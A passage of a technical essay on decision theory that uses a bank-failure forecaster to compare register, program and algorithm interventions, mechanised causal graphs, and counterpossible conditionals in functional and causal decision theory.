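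Defenders of the causal rule reply that the million is either in the box or not, and that Newcomb's predictor merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds to which boxes people take, not to how they reason. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds no consensus after decades of debate, and complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. Yudkowsky and Soares do name a measure, the utility that agents achieve in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. But they have no satisfactory formal definition of fairness.

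A more practical difficulty is drawing the graph. Experiments can help establish ordinary causal arrows, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no comparable method exists for finding what depends on a function's output. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory, FDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causality. It likewise concludes that FDT would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

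### Act, innards, algorithm

Another position lies between the two formulas. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, points out that we can use a causal graph to compute the result of a surgery, but the graph doesn't determine which surgery should represent an agent's options. She compares setting the agent's act, setting the agent's "innards" (the physical circuitry between what the agent senses and what the agent does), and setting the output of the algorithm that this circuitry implements.

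In Newcomb's problem, an agent who sets her act takes both boxes. An agent who sets her innards takes one box, provided the predictor scanned her brain, because her innards then physically cause both the prediction and the act. An agent who sets her algorithm's output also takes one box. The last two approaches differ when someone else runs the same algorithm without having examined the agent, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a distant copy. Setting the agent's innards has no physical effect on the copy, but setting the algorithm's output also changes what the copy does.

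The three nodes form a chain on one graph, from algorithm to innards to act. As Salamon explains in reply to a reader, an agent who sets a node has to treat it as uncorrelated with everything except its effects. An agent who sets her act must therefore treat it as uncorrelated with the prediction. If she sets a node earlier in the chain, its effects include more of the world, so she has to ignore fewer correlations.

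Some people find the top of this chain hard to accept. One comment on Salamon's post likens "platonic computation" to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. Another suggests relating the two physical processes directly, just as we can see that two plants are alike without supposing that both are instances of an abstract plant. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether such abstract objects exist, and say they posit one only to simplify the exposition. That seems good enough for the bank, since we can read "set a to 0.9" as an instruction to change r and t together without deciding what sort of thing a is.

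### The bank again

Setting the algorithm's result to q in the bank example puts q both on the screen and at the lender, so the chance of failure is

0.1 + 0.6q + 0.2q = 0.1 + 0.8q.

At 0.9 this equals the 0.82 found earlier. Setting the result to blank gives 0.1, while blanking only the register gives 0.2, because setting the result also blanks the lender's copy.

Without the lender, the two interventions would agree at every value of q. The chance of failure would be 0.1 + 0.6r, so both would give 0.64 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.1 for a blank. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the equivalent point about choices, that FDT behaves just like CDT when only the agent's own action depends on her decision function. A designer who is sure that nobody else runs or predicts the algorithm can ignore the distinction.

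Salamon's middle option also has a counterpart here: changing the program installed on the forecaster's machine. The effect depends on how other people got their copies. Suppose there are two lenders. One downloads the program from the forecaster's machine every morning and gets the forecast s. The other built its own system years ago from a published specification and gets t. Let the chance of failure be 0.1 + 0.6r + 0.05s + 0.15t, which is still 0.5 when every forecast is 0.5.

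| Point of intervention | Forecasts that change | Chance of failure at 0.9 | Chance of failure at blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output register | Screen | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| Installed program | Screen and first lender | 0.76 | 0.175 |
| Algorithm's result | Screen and both lenders | 0.82 | 0.1 |

An engineer could readily carry out either of the first two interventions, but the third is possible only in the limited sense of finding every copy of the algorithm and altering each one.

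### How far the change reaches

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives a one-sentence version of the theory that covers "all other instantiations and simulations" of the agent's computation. For a forecaster, these include all other runs of the same program on the same data, regardless of who runs them or on what hardware. They also include simulations of the forecaster within larger systems, such as a trading program that works out in advance what the screen will show.

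An algorithm intervention also affects people who work out the forecast without running the algorithm. A person can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 by multiplying 50 by 101, and the answer still depends on what the sum is. Similarly, a journalist who understands the algorithm well enough might see that it must return 0.5 for this bank, and warn her readers. An algorithm intervention changes her article, but a register intervention does not.

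Such people make mistakes, which we can model the way Yudkowsky and Soares do in Newcomb's problem. They give the predictor a separate variable for whether she is accurate, and don't change it when they set F. If the journalist is right nine times out of ten, we can keep her reliability fixed and recompute what she writes.

The intervention can also change past events. If the lender ran its copy last week on the same data, setting a to blank changes last week's lending decision. A predictor that interpreted the do-notation of Bengio and colleagues as an algorithm intervention could therefore break their rule against changing beliefs about the past, even if it did not treat the imposed forecast as evidence.

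A variable that merely resembles the algorithm's result is not downstream of it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators that happen to be pink. If the buyer of one had chosen green, the other would still be pink. Similarly, if a rating agency uses a quite different formula and also arrives at 0.5, its rating stays the same when we set a. The bank's level of reserves also stays the same, because it is an input to the algorithm.

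It is harder to say what to do with near-copies. Suppose the lender runs a cheaper version of the program that agrees with the original for 95% of banks, including this one. We could treat its result as depending on a, or as the output of a different function that happens to coincide with a here, and the first choice gives 0.1 for a blank while the second gives 0.2. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists this sort of case among its gaps, along with computations that reason about others without simulating them exactly. The register had a boundary problem as well, with its log files and power draw, but there we could overwrite a channel and watch what happened. No such test is available for the result of an abstract computation. (A separate objection holds that we cannot coherently suppose a deterministic algorithm to return anything other than what it does return.)

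### From choices to forecasts

Timeless and functional decision theory are theories of how an agent should choose. They do not define what a forecast is about, so a designer who uses the algorithm intervention to define this needs a further argument.

The calculator argument concerns what an observer should believe, and it applies equally to someone watching a forecaster and to an agent thinking about herself. The reason for *setting* the algorithm's output, however, is that agents who choose this way end up richer in problems like Newcomb's. That is no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.2 as a no-influence forecast, because no such payoff depends on which number is used. The better figure depends on what the user wants to know. A regulator considering switching off the screen should ask for 0.2, since the lender will carry on as before. One who wants to know how the bank would do if nobody relied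 on this algorithm's forecast should ask for 0.1.

Choosing also requires less of a hypothetical than forecasting does. The causal rule recommends taking both boxes without estimating p, because p adds the same amount to both options. An error that shifts every option equally doesn't change the choice, but it makes a forecast wrong by that amount. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, treating them as tools for evaluating options rather than as mind-independent possible worlds. A target world must be more definite, because no one can score a forecast against it unless someone can say what the chance of failure is there.

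An agent compares outputs that her function could in principle return, such as "one box" and "both boxes", but the bank's algorithm always returns a number. To set its result to blank, we have to add blank to its range and specify how each copy's owner would respond to it. The bank formula does this by counting a blank as zero.

An algorithm intervention for forecasting should set the functional node but keep conditioning on the data, as the causal rule does. Functional decision theory instead lets the agent's observations change along with her output, as with the two transparent boxes. Suppose the bank's managers ran the algorithm on a draft of their accounts and published them only because the result was no higher than 0.5. If we set the result for those accounts to 0.9 and recompute everything downstream, the managers never publish them, and the forecaster reads different accounts. Someone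 who asks about the bank with these accounts presumably wants them held fixed.

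## Mechanism variables in causal graphs, read physically or logically

Yudkowsky and Soares add a node by hand for one particular function. A *mechanised causal graph* instead gives every ordinary variable V a second variable, its *mechanism*, with an arrow into V. The mechanism's value is the conditional distribution of V given its direct causes. If V is a decision, its mechanism is a *decision rule*, which maps what the decision-maker observes to what she does.

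In the bank example, the mechanism of the number on the screen is the program that turns the bank's data into a forecast. The mechanism of the lender's number is whatever procedure the lender uses. The mechanism of the bank's failure is the formula 0.1 + 0.6r + 0.2t. Whether the first of these is the same as the algorithm node depends on what we mean by setting that mechanism.

The statistician Philip Dawid drew mechanism variables in 2002, with no arrows between them. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, added arrows from one mechanism to another, because people choose their decision rules based on how everything else works. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, used the same construction to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. *Causal Foundations of Collective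 Agency* (2026) keeps this construction and suggests a neural network's parameters as an example of a mechanism.

### What the extra nodes add

Kenton and colleagues illustrate mechanism variables with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. The plain graph runs from the mouse's choice to its position to whether it finds the cheese. It doesn't show that the mouse would start choosing left if it knew the cheese had been changed to be on the left nine times out of ten. The mechanised graph represents this dependence with an arrow from the mechanism for finding cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

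Such arrows break the standard assumption of modularity, which *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes as meaning that an intervention can change one or a few mechanisms without changing the others. The do-calculus depends on this assumption. Moving the cheese also changes the mouse's rule, so the plain graph of the mouse is not modular. Giving each mechanism its own equation restores modularity, because we can then replace one equation and recompute the mechanisms that respond to it.

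Leaving these arrows out can change a conclusion about safety. In 2021 Everitt and others proposed a content recommender scored on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of on real clicks. In their graph, no path runs from the opinions shaped by the recommendations to the score, so they concluded that the recommender has no incentive to shape opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that the graph doesn't show where the user model came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model, then the score, and then the recommender's policy. They conclude that we can trust this kind of incentive analysis only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

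The bank fails that test whenever the lender's procedure depends on the forecaster's program, so the same caution applies to the counterfactual oracle's diagram.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in a graph with mechanism variables but not in one without them, though the two are essentially the same causal model. This objection matters less for forecasting, where we want to know which changes affect the bank and don't need to decide what counts as an agent.

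### Whether the others know

An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as a predictor's output register, changes the variable's value but not its mechanism. Hammond and colleagues call such an intervention *post-policy*, because it happens after the other agents have chosen their policies. In a *pre-policy* intervention, the other agents learn of the change before they choose, so they can adapt to it.

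They illustrate this with a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm's automated hiring system has only one input, whether the worker went to university. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university and the hiring system has no information about the intervention. The worker's expected payoff is 3.5 if the system was going to hire graduates and −1.5 if it was going to reject them, and the game has equilibria of both kinds.

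Now suppose the firm hears in advance that a lottery will send half of all workers to university. A degree then gives no information about temperament. Hiring a random worker is worth 0.5 to the firm and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so it hires everybody, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

The 0.6 in the bank formula is likewise part of the depositors' rule for reacting to the screen. If somebody overwrites the screen with 0.9 and the depositors don't know, the chance of failure is 0.74, as before. If a newspaper has already reported the hack and the depositors ignore the number, the chance is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, the same as with a blank screen.

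Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference lies in what people know when they choose, not in the order of events. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the analysis to changes that only some of the parties know about. In the hacked screen example, it matters whether the depositors know about the hack but not whether the lender does, because nobody at the lender looks at the screen.

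Kenton and colleagues explain the distinction using repeated rounds. A mechanism intervention is like a change that lasts for many rounds, so others can learn about it, while an intervention on an ordinary variable changes a single round after everyone's behaviour has settled. A regulator who blanks the screen for years may therefore see something quite different from one who blanks it for one morning, because depositors have time to find another source of news.

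A register intervention removes the influence of a particular forecast, but the forecaster's rule can still affect the bank. Suppose the forecaster withholds every forecast above 0.8, and depositors who know this react to a blank screen as they would to a forecast of 0.9. If somebody blanks the screen without telling them, the chance of failure is 0.74 instead of 0.2. Kenton and colleagues describe a game with a similar structure, in which a player's move has no effect on her own payoff but her decision rule does, because the other player's rule responds to hers.

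### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli show that "setting a policy" is ambiguous even when the graph has a node for the policy. Their example is the *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which two players each cooperate or defect. From best to worst, a player's possible outcomes are defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. One player can see that her opponent has the same source code as she does. She knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both of them, but she can find out what that policy does only by deciding.

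Setting her policy to "cooperate" has two readings, which MacDermott and colleagues call physical and logical. On the physical reading, we change what the code compiled into on her machine. Her twin's policy stays the same, because the source code is a common cause of the two policies and neither affects the other. On the logical reading, we change how the code compiles in all cases, which changes the twin's policy as well.

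```
physical:   source code → her policy → her move
            source code → twin's policy → twin's move

logical:    her policy → her move
            her policy → twin's policy → twin's move
```

With the payoffs that Mishra and colleagues use for a Prisoner's Dilemma, the physical and logical readings lead to different choices. Each player gets one year in prison if both cooperate and two if both defect. A lone defector goes free and a lone cooperator gets five years. Let c be the chance that the twin cooperates. On the physical reading, the player's expected sentence is 5 − 4c years if she cooperates and 2 − 2c if she defects. Defecting always shortens it by at least a year, so she defects. On the logical reading, she gets one year if she cooperates and two if she defects, so she cooperates.

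MacDermott and colleagues note that one could imagine the two policies in the logical graph causing each other. They draw only one arrow because they model the world from one player's point of view. A forecast has no such privileged point of view, since the forecaster's run and the lender's run have the same status. In the bank model, the algorithm node is a parent of both runs, so neither has to be treated as the cause of the other.

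They then sort decision theories by what each one sets or conditions on. Let U be the agent's utility, D her decision, Rule her decision rule, and x what she has observed.

```
evidential:            E[ U | D = d, Obs = x ]
causal:                E[ U | do(D = d), Obs = x ]    physical graph
updateful functional:  E[ U | do(D = d), Obs = x ]    logical graph
updateless causal:     E[ U | do(Rule = π) ]          physical graph
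functional:            E[ U | do(Rule = π) ]          logical graph
```

Under an *updateless* theory, the agent chooses a whole rule without conditioning on what it has seen. The second and third formulas are identical, as are the last two, and only the graph differs within each pair.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
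| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless causal decision theory and functional decision theory differ only in the last column, where a physical change to one player doesn't affect her copy, as with Salamon's "innards".

A bank forecast seems to need a logical intervention that keeps the data fixed, which corresponds to the third row. MacDermott and colleagues believe nobody had described this theory before. They suggest graphing it by reversing the arrow between rule and decision, so that setting the decision changes the rule.

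### Three lenders

The same ambiguity affects the forecaster's program. Suppose we change the program so that it returns q for this bank. This could mean changing what is installed on the forecaster's machine (the physical reading) or what the program returns wherever anyone runs it (the logical reading). How much the difference matters depends on where the lender gets its number. The lender might run its own copy of the program (as it has so far), scan the forecaster's machine and work out the forecast from the code, or read the forecast off the screen.

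```
own copy, physical:   source code → forecaster's program → r
                      source code → lender's program → t
own copy, logical:    forecaster's program → r
                      forecaster's program → lender's program → t
scan:                 forecaster's program → r
                      forecaster's program → lender's procedure → t
screen:               forecaster's program → r → t
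```

The table gives the chance of failure for each combination, first for a forecast of 0.9 and then for a blank.

| How the lender gets its number | Set the register | Change the program on the forecaster's machine | Change what the program returns everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own copy | 0.74, 0.2 | 0.74, 0.2 | 0.82, 0.1 |
| Scans the forecaster's code | 0.74, 0.2 | 0.82, 0.1 | 0.82, 0.1 |
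| Reads the screen | 0.82, 0.1 | 0.82, 0.1 | 0.82, 0.1 |

If the lender reads the screen, a register intervention is enough. If it scans the code, a change to the forecaster's machine reaches the lender physically, provided the scan comes after the change. For physical changes made today, a lender that scanned the machine last week belongs in the first row. If the lender runs its own copy, a change to the forecaster's algorithm reaches it only on the logical reading.

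A mechanism variable is therefore an algorithm node only if we read the intervention logically, and the notation doesn't require that reading. The graphs for the scan and for the logical version of the copy have the same shape. In the scan, an engineer could test the arrow from program to lender by altering the forecaster's code and seeing whether the lender's number changes. The same test would show no effect in the copy.

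### Whole rules and single results

In functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, an intervention sets what a rule returns on the current observation. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues treat it as setting the whole rule. This is a substantial simplification for a forecaster, whose rule covers every bank. Suppose our bank's depositors also react to n, the forecast for a neighbouring bank, and the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.5r + 0.1n + 0.2t. With every forecast at 0.5, the chance is still 0.5. If the algorithm returns a blank for our bank alone, everywhere it is computed, the chance falls to 0.15. If we replace the whole rule with one that always returns a blank, it falls to 0.1. Someone who asks for a forecast free of "the algorithm's influence" could want either figure.

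MacDermott and colleagues also hold that accurate predictions should depend on an agent's decision rule, not on her decision. The reason is clearest when both boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees the prediction before she decides. If the prediction and the decision depended on each other, the graph would contain a cycle. An agent could also follow the rule "take one box only if the million is missing", which would make every prediction false. One earlier response was to ban agents from following such rules. Making the prediction depend on the rule instead removes the cycle, because arrows then run from the rule to the prediction and from both to the decision. The predictor now forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a full box, which is well defined even if she never sees one.

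A forecasting algorithm can cause the same trouble. Suppose the lender publishes a guess at the forecast, and the algorithm takes this guess as an input. If the algorithm returns 0.3 when the guess is 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise, no guess can be right. But the lender can still predict the rule by working out what the algorithm would return for each possible guess.

### Learning what a change would do

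Kenton and colleagues require the modeller to specify how to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms. For causal decision theory, MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher finds many similar agents facing the same problem, assigns them actions at random, and records what happens. She must assign the actions from outside the system, so that a predictor could not have foreseen them. Updateless causal decision theory requires the same experiment with randomly assigned rules instead of actions. In the bank example, the researcher puts random numbers on the screen in the first experiment and installs randomly chosen programs on the forecaster's machine in the second.

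They know of no such experiment for the logical reading. We can often imagine how the world would look if a piece of code compiled differently everywhere, but they admit that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to discover the effects of such a change through observation and experiment.

Replacing the program on both machines at once is two physical interventions, though it can imitate a logical one. With blanks on both, it gives the expected 0.1, but the researcher must decide beforehand which machines to include. If the lender runs only a near-copy of the program, the researcher can't learn from the experiment whether to include the lender's machine.

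Kenton and colleagues also advise choosing variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. The twins' policies meet this standard on the physical reading, because somebody could tamper with just one machine. On the logical reading they don't, since the same code cannot compile into two different policies. (Whether it could compile into anything other than what it does compile into is a further question.)

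MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent that only has to choose can avoid the learning problem by conditioning on its decision rule instead of setting it. Conditioning requires only a model of correlations. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

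The substitute works less well for forecasts. Even with the accounts held fixed, a good program's returning 0.9 is evidence that banks with such accounts often fail, so conditioning on that result would also raise our estimate of the 0.1 baseline.

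## Whether a deterministic algorithm can be supposed to give a different result

Setting the algorithm's result to 0.9 in the bank example means supposing that a particular program, run on particular data, returns a value other than the one it actually returns. One can object that this supposition has no content.

1. What the program returns on this data is a mathematical fact, like the product of 123 and 456.
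2. Mathematical facts could not have been otherwise. The program returns 0.5, so there is no possible world in which it returns 0.9 on this data.
3. On the standard account of conditionals, "if A had been true, B would have been true" is automatically true when no possible world makes A true.
4. So it is true that if the program had returned 0.9, the chance of failure would have been 0.82. But it is equally true that the chance would have been 0.74, or zero, and the algorithm intervention therefore picks out no number at all.

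On the standard account, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. If there are no possible worlds in which A is true, the conditional is automatically true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. The standard account counts it as true that if he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, and also that if he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Only the first of these *counterpossibles* (conditionals whose "if" clause could not be true) sounds right.

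In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from the way mathematicians argue. In a proof by contradiction, they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever they can derive B from A. But they can derive anything from a mathematical falsehood. If our program returns both 0.5 and 0.9, then 0 = 0.4, so 0 = 1, so all numbers are equal, and we can derive any value for the chance of failure.

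Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no possible world contains a different result, but they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about the consequences of unproved conjectures, some of which must be false. This comparison helps only someone who doesn't yet know what the program returns. An analyst who hasn't run it can treat 0.9 as a result it may actually return, but a regulator who has already read 0.5 on the screen can't, and still wants to know how the bank would do without the forecast.

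### Counterpossibles that can be false

Many philosophers reject the standard account of these conditionals. In 1997 Daniel Nolan added impossible worlds to the possible ones. He required every possible world to be more similar to ours than any impossible world, so that ordinary conditionals keep their usual truth values. Timothy Williamson defends the standard account, partly because it gives a stronger logic.

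Huang and Wen distinguish impossible worlds that obey classical logic from "anti-logical" worlds, where each sentence is true or false independently of the others, so a sentence and its negation can both be true. A world where gold has atomic number 50 is of the first kind. Gold has atomic number 79 by its nature, so it could not have had atomic number 50, but if we suppose that it did, we can still conclude that it would be a metal. An extended version of their system requires every "if" clause to select at least one world, so a conditional is not automatically true just because its "if" clause is impossible.

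This shows that a conditional about the program's result can be false, but not which of these conditionals are false. The system contains no arithmetic, so we have to decide whether a program that returns 0.9 belongs with gold of atomic number 50 or with outright contradictions. We also have to decide whether the lender's copy returns 0.9 too in the selected worlds. The axioms don't favour 0.82 over 0.74.

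Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* surveys other accounts. Some add nodes to causal graphs for facts that could not have been otherwise, and the algorithm node is one such node. Others treat the supposition as a temporary change in what our words mean. On these accounts, we let "the program's result on this data" stand for 0.9 and see what follows.

The second approach fits the bank equations well. Replacing a = 0.5 with a = 0.9 contradicts nothing in them, because the program's code isn't in the model. The equations r = a and t = a then give 0.82. A contradiction would arise only if we added the code and enough arithmetic to work out what it returns. I think this answers the objection that the intervention has no content. But the answer depends entirely on r = a and t = a being the right equations to keep, and we need some other reason to think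 they are. Kocurek concedes that context determines which reinterpretations are reasonable.

Schwarz also worries about probabilities. Someone who supposes that the program returns 0.9 presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that it returns 0.5. Probability theory doesn't allow her to be certain of both the axioms and the supposed result. Kocurek replies that we should distinguish the "not" in her reasoning from the "not" we use to describe her. Hers may behave strangely under an impossible supposition while the probabilities we assign still add up to one. For the bank, we can avoid the problem more simply by leaving the code out of the model, because the model then contains no arithmetic that conflicts with the supposed result.

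### Supposing a different program

Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares chose an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. Such agents are possible, so this is an ordinary supposition about a contingent fact. The corresponding supposition for the bank is that the forecaster uses a different program that returns 0.9 on this data. The first two premises of the objection may be true of the program we have, but they don't make this supposition impossible.

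Kocurek explains the difference by whether "the agent's algorithm" is a name or a description. If it names a particular function, the output can't vary, but if it describes whatever function the agent uses, the output can. Kocurek thinks the description is enough for most people, who don't know what algorithm they follow, but not for an artificial agent that can read its own source code and is certain it would be running that code whatever the output. A forecaster's designers usually know its code too.

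The proposal has a different weakness for forecasting, because it changes only the forecaster's program. A lender with its own copy still gets 0.5, and the chance of failure is the same as under a register intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this with an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They point out that a predictor of the original function would still predict the original. To change the prediction too, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts the old function predicts as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the counterpossible.

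Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, suggests putting the new function into every linked process at once. This supposition consistently describes a possible world, and for the bank it gives the same figures as an algorithm intervention. However, someone has to supply the list of linked processes, and Leong leaves open how similar the new function must be to the old one.

This second gap matters because many programs return 0.9 for our bank. Schwarz asks whether we may hold a function's other outputs fixed when we suppose that it returns a different output for one input. In the earlier example where depositors also react to a neighbouring bank's forecast, the chance of failure is 0.78 if the new program changes only our bank's forecast to 0.9, and 0.82 if it returns 0.9 for both banks.

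### Holding part of a running program fixed

Another approach is to intervene on the computation while it runs. In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, Ibeling and Icard (2018) use a definition from Icard (2017). They model a program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. An intervention holds chosen cells of the tape at chosen values throughout the run. "If X, then Y" is true when every halting run of the altered machine leaves a tape on which Y holds.

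The altered machine is a different machine, and what it does is a mathematical fact, so we don't have to suppose anything impossible. But if we hold the forecaster's answer cell at 0.9, the lender's machine still returns 0.5, and we get 0.74 again. Holding the cell fixed is a register intervention made just before the number leaves the computer.

To get an algorithm intervention, we could write one large program that simulates the whole situation, including the depositors and the lender. Suppose it runs the forecasting routine once, stores the answer in a single cell, and copies it to both the screen and the lender. Holding that cell at 0.9 gives 0.82. Another programmer might run the routine separately for the forecaster and the lender, in which case holding the forecaster's cell at 0.9 gives 0.74. The two simulations produce the same output if nobody intervenes. The first yields an algorithm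 intervention only because its programmer decided that the forecaster and the lender share one result.

Interventions on programs can also behave in ways that interventions on structural equations cannot. A program can write a new value to a cell, read the cell back, and follow different instructions if the value hasn't changed. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) notes that even holding a variable at its actual value may therefore affect a run, and excludes such programs when comparing the two kinds of model. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) describes code that enters an infinite loop under only one particular intervention. By Ibeling and Icard's definition, any claim about the result of a run that never halts is true, so claims about the result of that intervention are again trivially true.

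### Ties that are not causal

The forecaster's result and the lender's result always match, though neither causes the other. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends causal models to include non-causal constraints like this one. In one example, the weather sets the temperature in Celsius at 35, a constraint links Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40 degrees Celsius or above. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104 and change nothing else, the Celsius equation still gives 35, which violates the constraint. The model then has no solution, so every claim about what would happen to the patient is vacuously true.

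Their remedy is a second operation, which *disconnects* a variable from its equation and lets the constraint determine it. With Celsius disconnected, setting Fahrenheit to 104 makes Celsius 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

We can write the bank the same way, with s for the result of the forecaster's run:

```
s = 0.5
t = 0.5
r = s
constraint: s = t
chance of failure = 0.1 + 0.6r + 0.2t
```

If we only set s to 0.9, the model has no solution, which reproduces the triviality objection without referring to possible worlds. If we also disconnect t, the constraint makes t = 0.9 and the chance of failure is 0.82. Setting r to 0.9 instead requires no disconnection, because the constraint doesn't involve the screen, and the chance of failure is 0.74. Of the proposals so far, this one expresses the two interventions most clearly within a single model.

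Intervening on the algorithm works because the constraint requires the two runs to agree but doesn't fix the value they agree on. If we also required s to be the number the code really yields, only the value 0.5 would have a solution, whatever we disconnected. So a modeller who wants to intervene on the algorithm has to know which runs are tied and include that tie, but leave out the mathematics that fixes their common value.

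### Which processes run the same algorithm

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. Its example is a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The calculator computes the negative of each answer if the sign means the same abroad as here, but runs our algorithm in a different notation if the sign means the opposite there. MacAskill holds that there are only the two physical processes and our choice of how to interpret them. With enough freedom of interpretation, part of the US economy might count as running the same algorithm as an agent, and would then have to change whenever we changed the algorithm's output.

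*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to MacAskill and Schwarz, gives up on defining sameness and looks for translations instead. Two functions f and g count as equivalent if we can relabel inputs and outputs so that

relabelled f(x) = g(relabelled x).

The two calculators pass this test, whatever the foreign minus sign means. The relabelling may cover only some inputs. An agent weights it by how likely it is to be correct, which she can check by reading code or searching for inputs on which the two processes differ. To exclude far-fetched matches such as the economy, she considers only matches she can gain from acting on. Someone making a no-influence forecast can't use this last filter, because the forecast is meant to ignore what the forecaster could gain, so they have to rely on reading code and searching for differences.

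Some imperfect copies are easy to handle. Suppose the lender's program copies the forecaster's but rounds its answer to the nearest tenth. If we set the forecaster's result to 0.93, the lender gets 0.9, and the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.558 + 0.18 = 0.838. This calculation requires only that the lender's answer be a function of the forecaster's, so we don't need to decide whether the two programs are "the same" algorithm. Setting the lender's answer to 0.9 is less definite, because the forecaster's result could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95. Beckers and colleagues would call this an ambiguous intervention, like raising a patient's total cholesterol without saying which kind.

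A distilled model, which is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one's answers, is a harder case. Suppose the lender's distilled model learned from the forecasts for thousands of other banks and agrees with the forecaster on 95% of new ones, including ours. The 95% measures how often the two programs in fact agree, not how likely the smaller one's answer would be to change with the larger one's. It is therefore the wrong weight to use in calculating 0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.74 = 0.816 for a forecast of 0.9. A rating agency with its own formula might agree with the forecaster just as often. If only the answer for our bank had been different, the training data would have been the same and the distilled model would still have returned 0.5, so 0.74 seems the better figure. If the larger program had given every bank a worse forecast before the training, the distilled model would have learned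 to give worse forecasts too.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) asks a similar question about neighbouring versions of Anthropic's Claude. If one version's algorithm had a different output, would the next version's output also be different? A commenter replies that two processes are relevantly the same if learning one's output helps you work out the other's. This test is a good guide to what we should believe, but the rating agency's formula can also pass it.

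Suppose the lender relies on an analyst who guesses the forecast correctly nine times in ten and otherwise sends nothing. If she works through the forecaster's method and sometimes gets stuck, her guess depends on the algorithm's result, and blanking that result lowers the chance of failure to 0.1. But she might simply have noticed that banks in a certain region usually get 0.5, much as MacAskill's predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English both. Her guess would then stay the same if we blanked the result, so the lender would receive 0.45 on average and the chance of failure would be 0.19. She is right nine times in ten in both cases, so we cannot tell from her record which figure to use.

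MacAskill objects that as a predictor gradually becomes more sophisticated, functional decision theory must at some point jump from recommending both boxes to recommending one. A forecast need not jump. If we think our analyst is equally likely to use the method or the region, we can average the two figures and get 0.145. Averaging helps when we are unsure how she guesses, but not if we know exactly how she guesses and still can't say whether what she does counts as running the algorithm.

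### Which other facts change with the result

Even when we know which computations are involved, it may be unclear which of them to hold fixed. Gary Drescher raised this problem with Yudkowsky in 2009. In his version, the observation is a million dollars in a box. In the bank example, it can be a light in the regulator's office that comes on when exactly one of two programs flags the bank. The forecaster's program flags the bank when the forecast is above 0.4, and a rival program uses different methods. The light is on and the forecaster's program has flagged the bank, so the rival has not. A flag from the rival would frighten investors and add 0.05 to the chance of failure.

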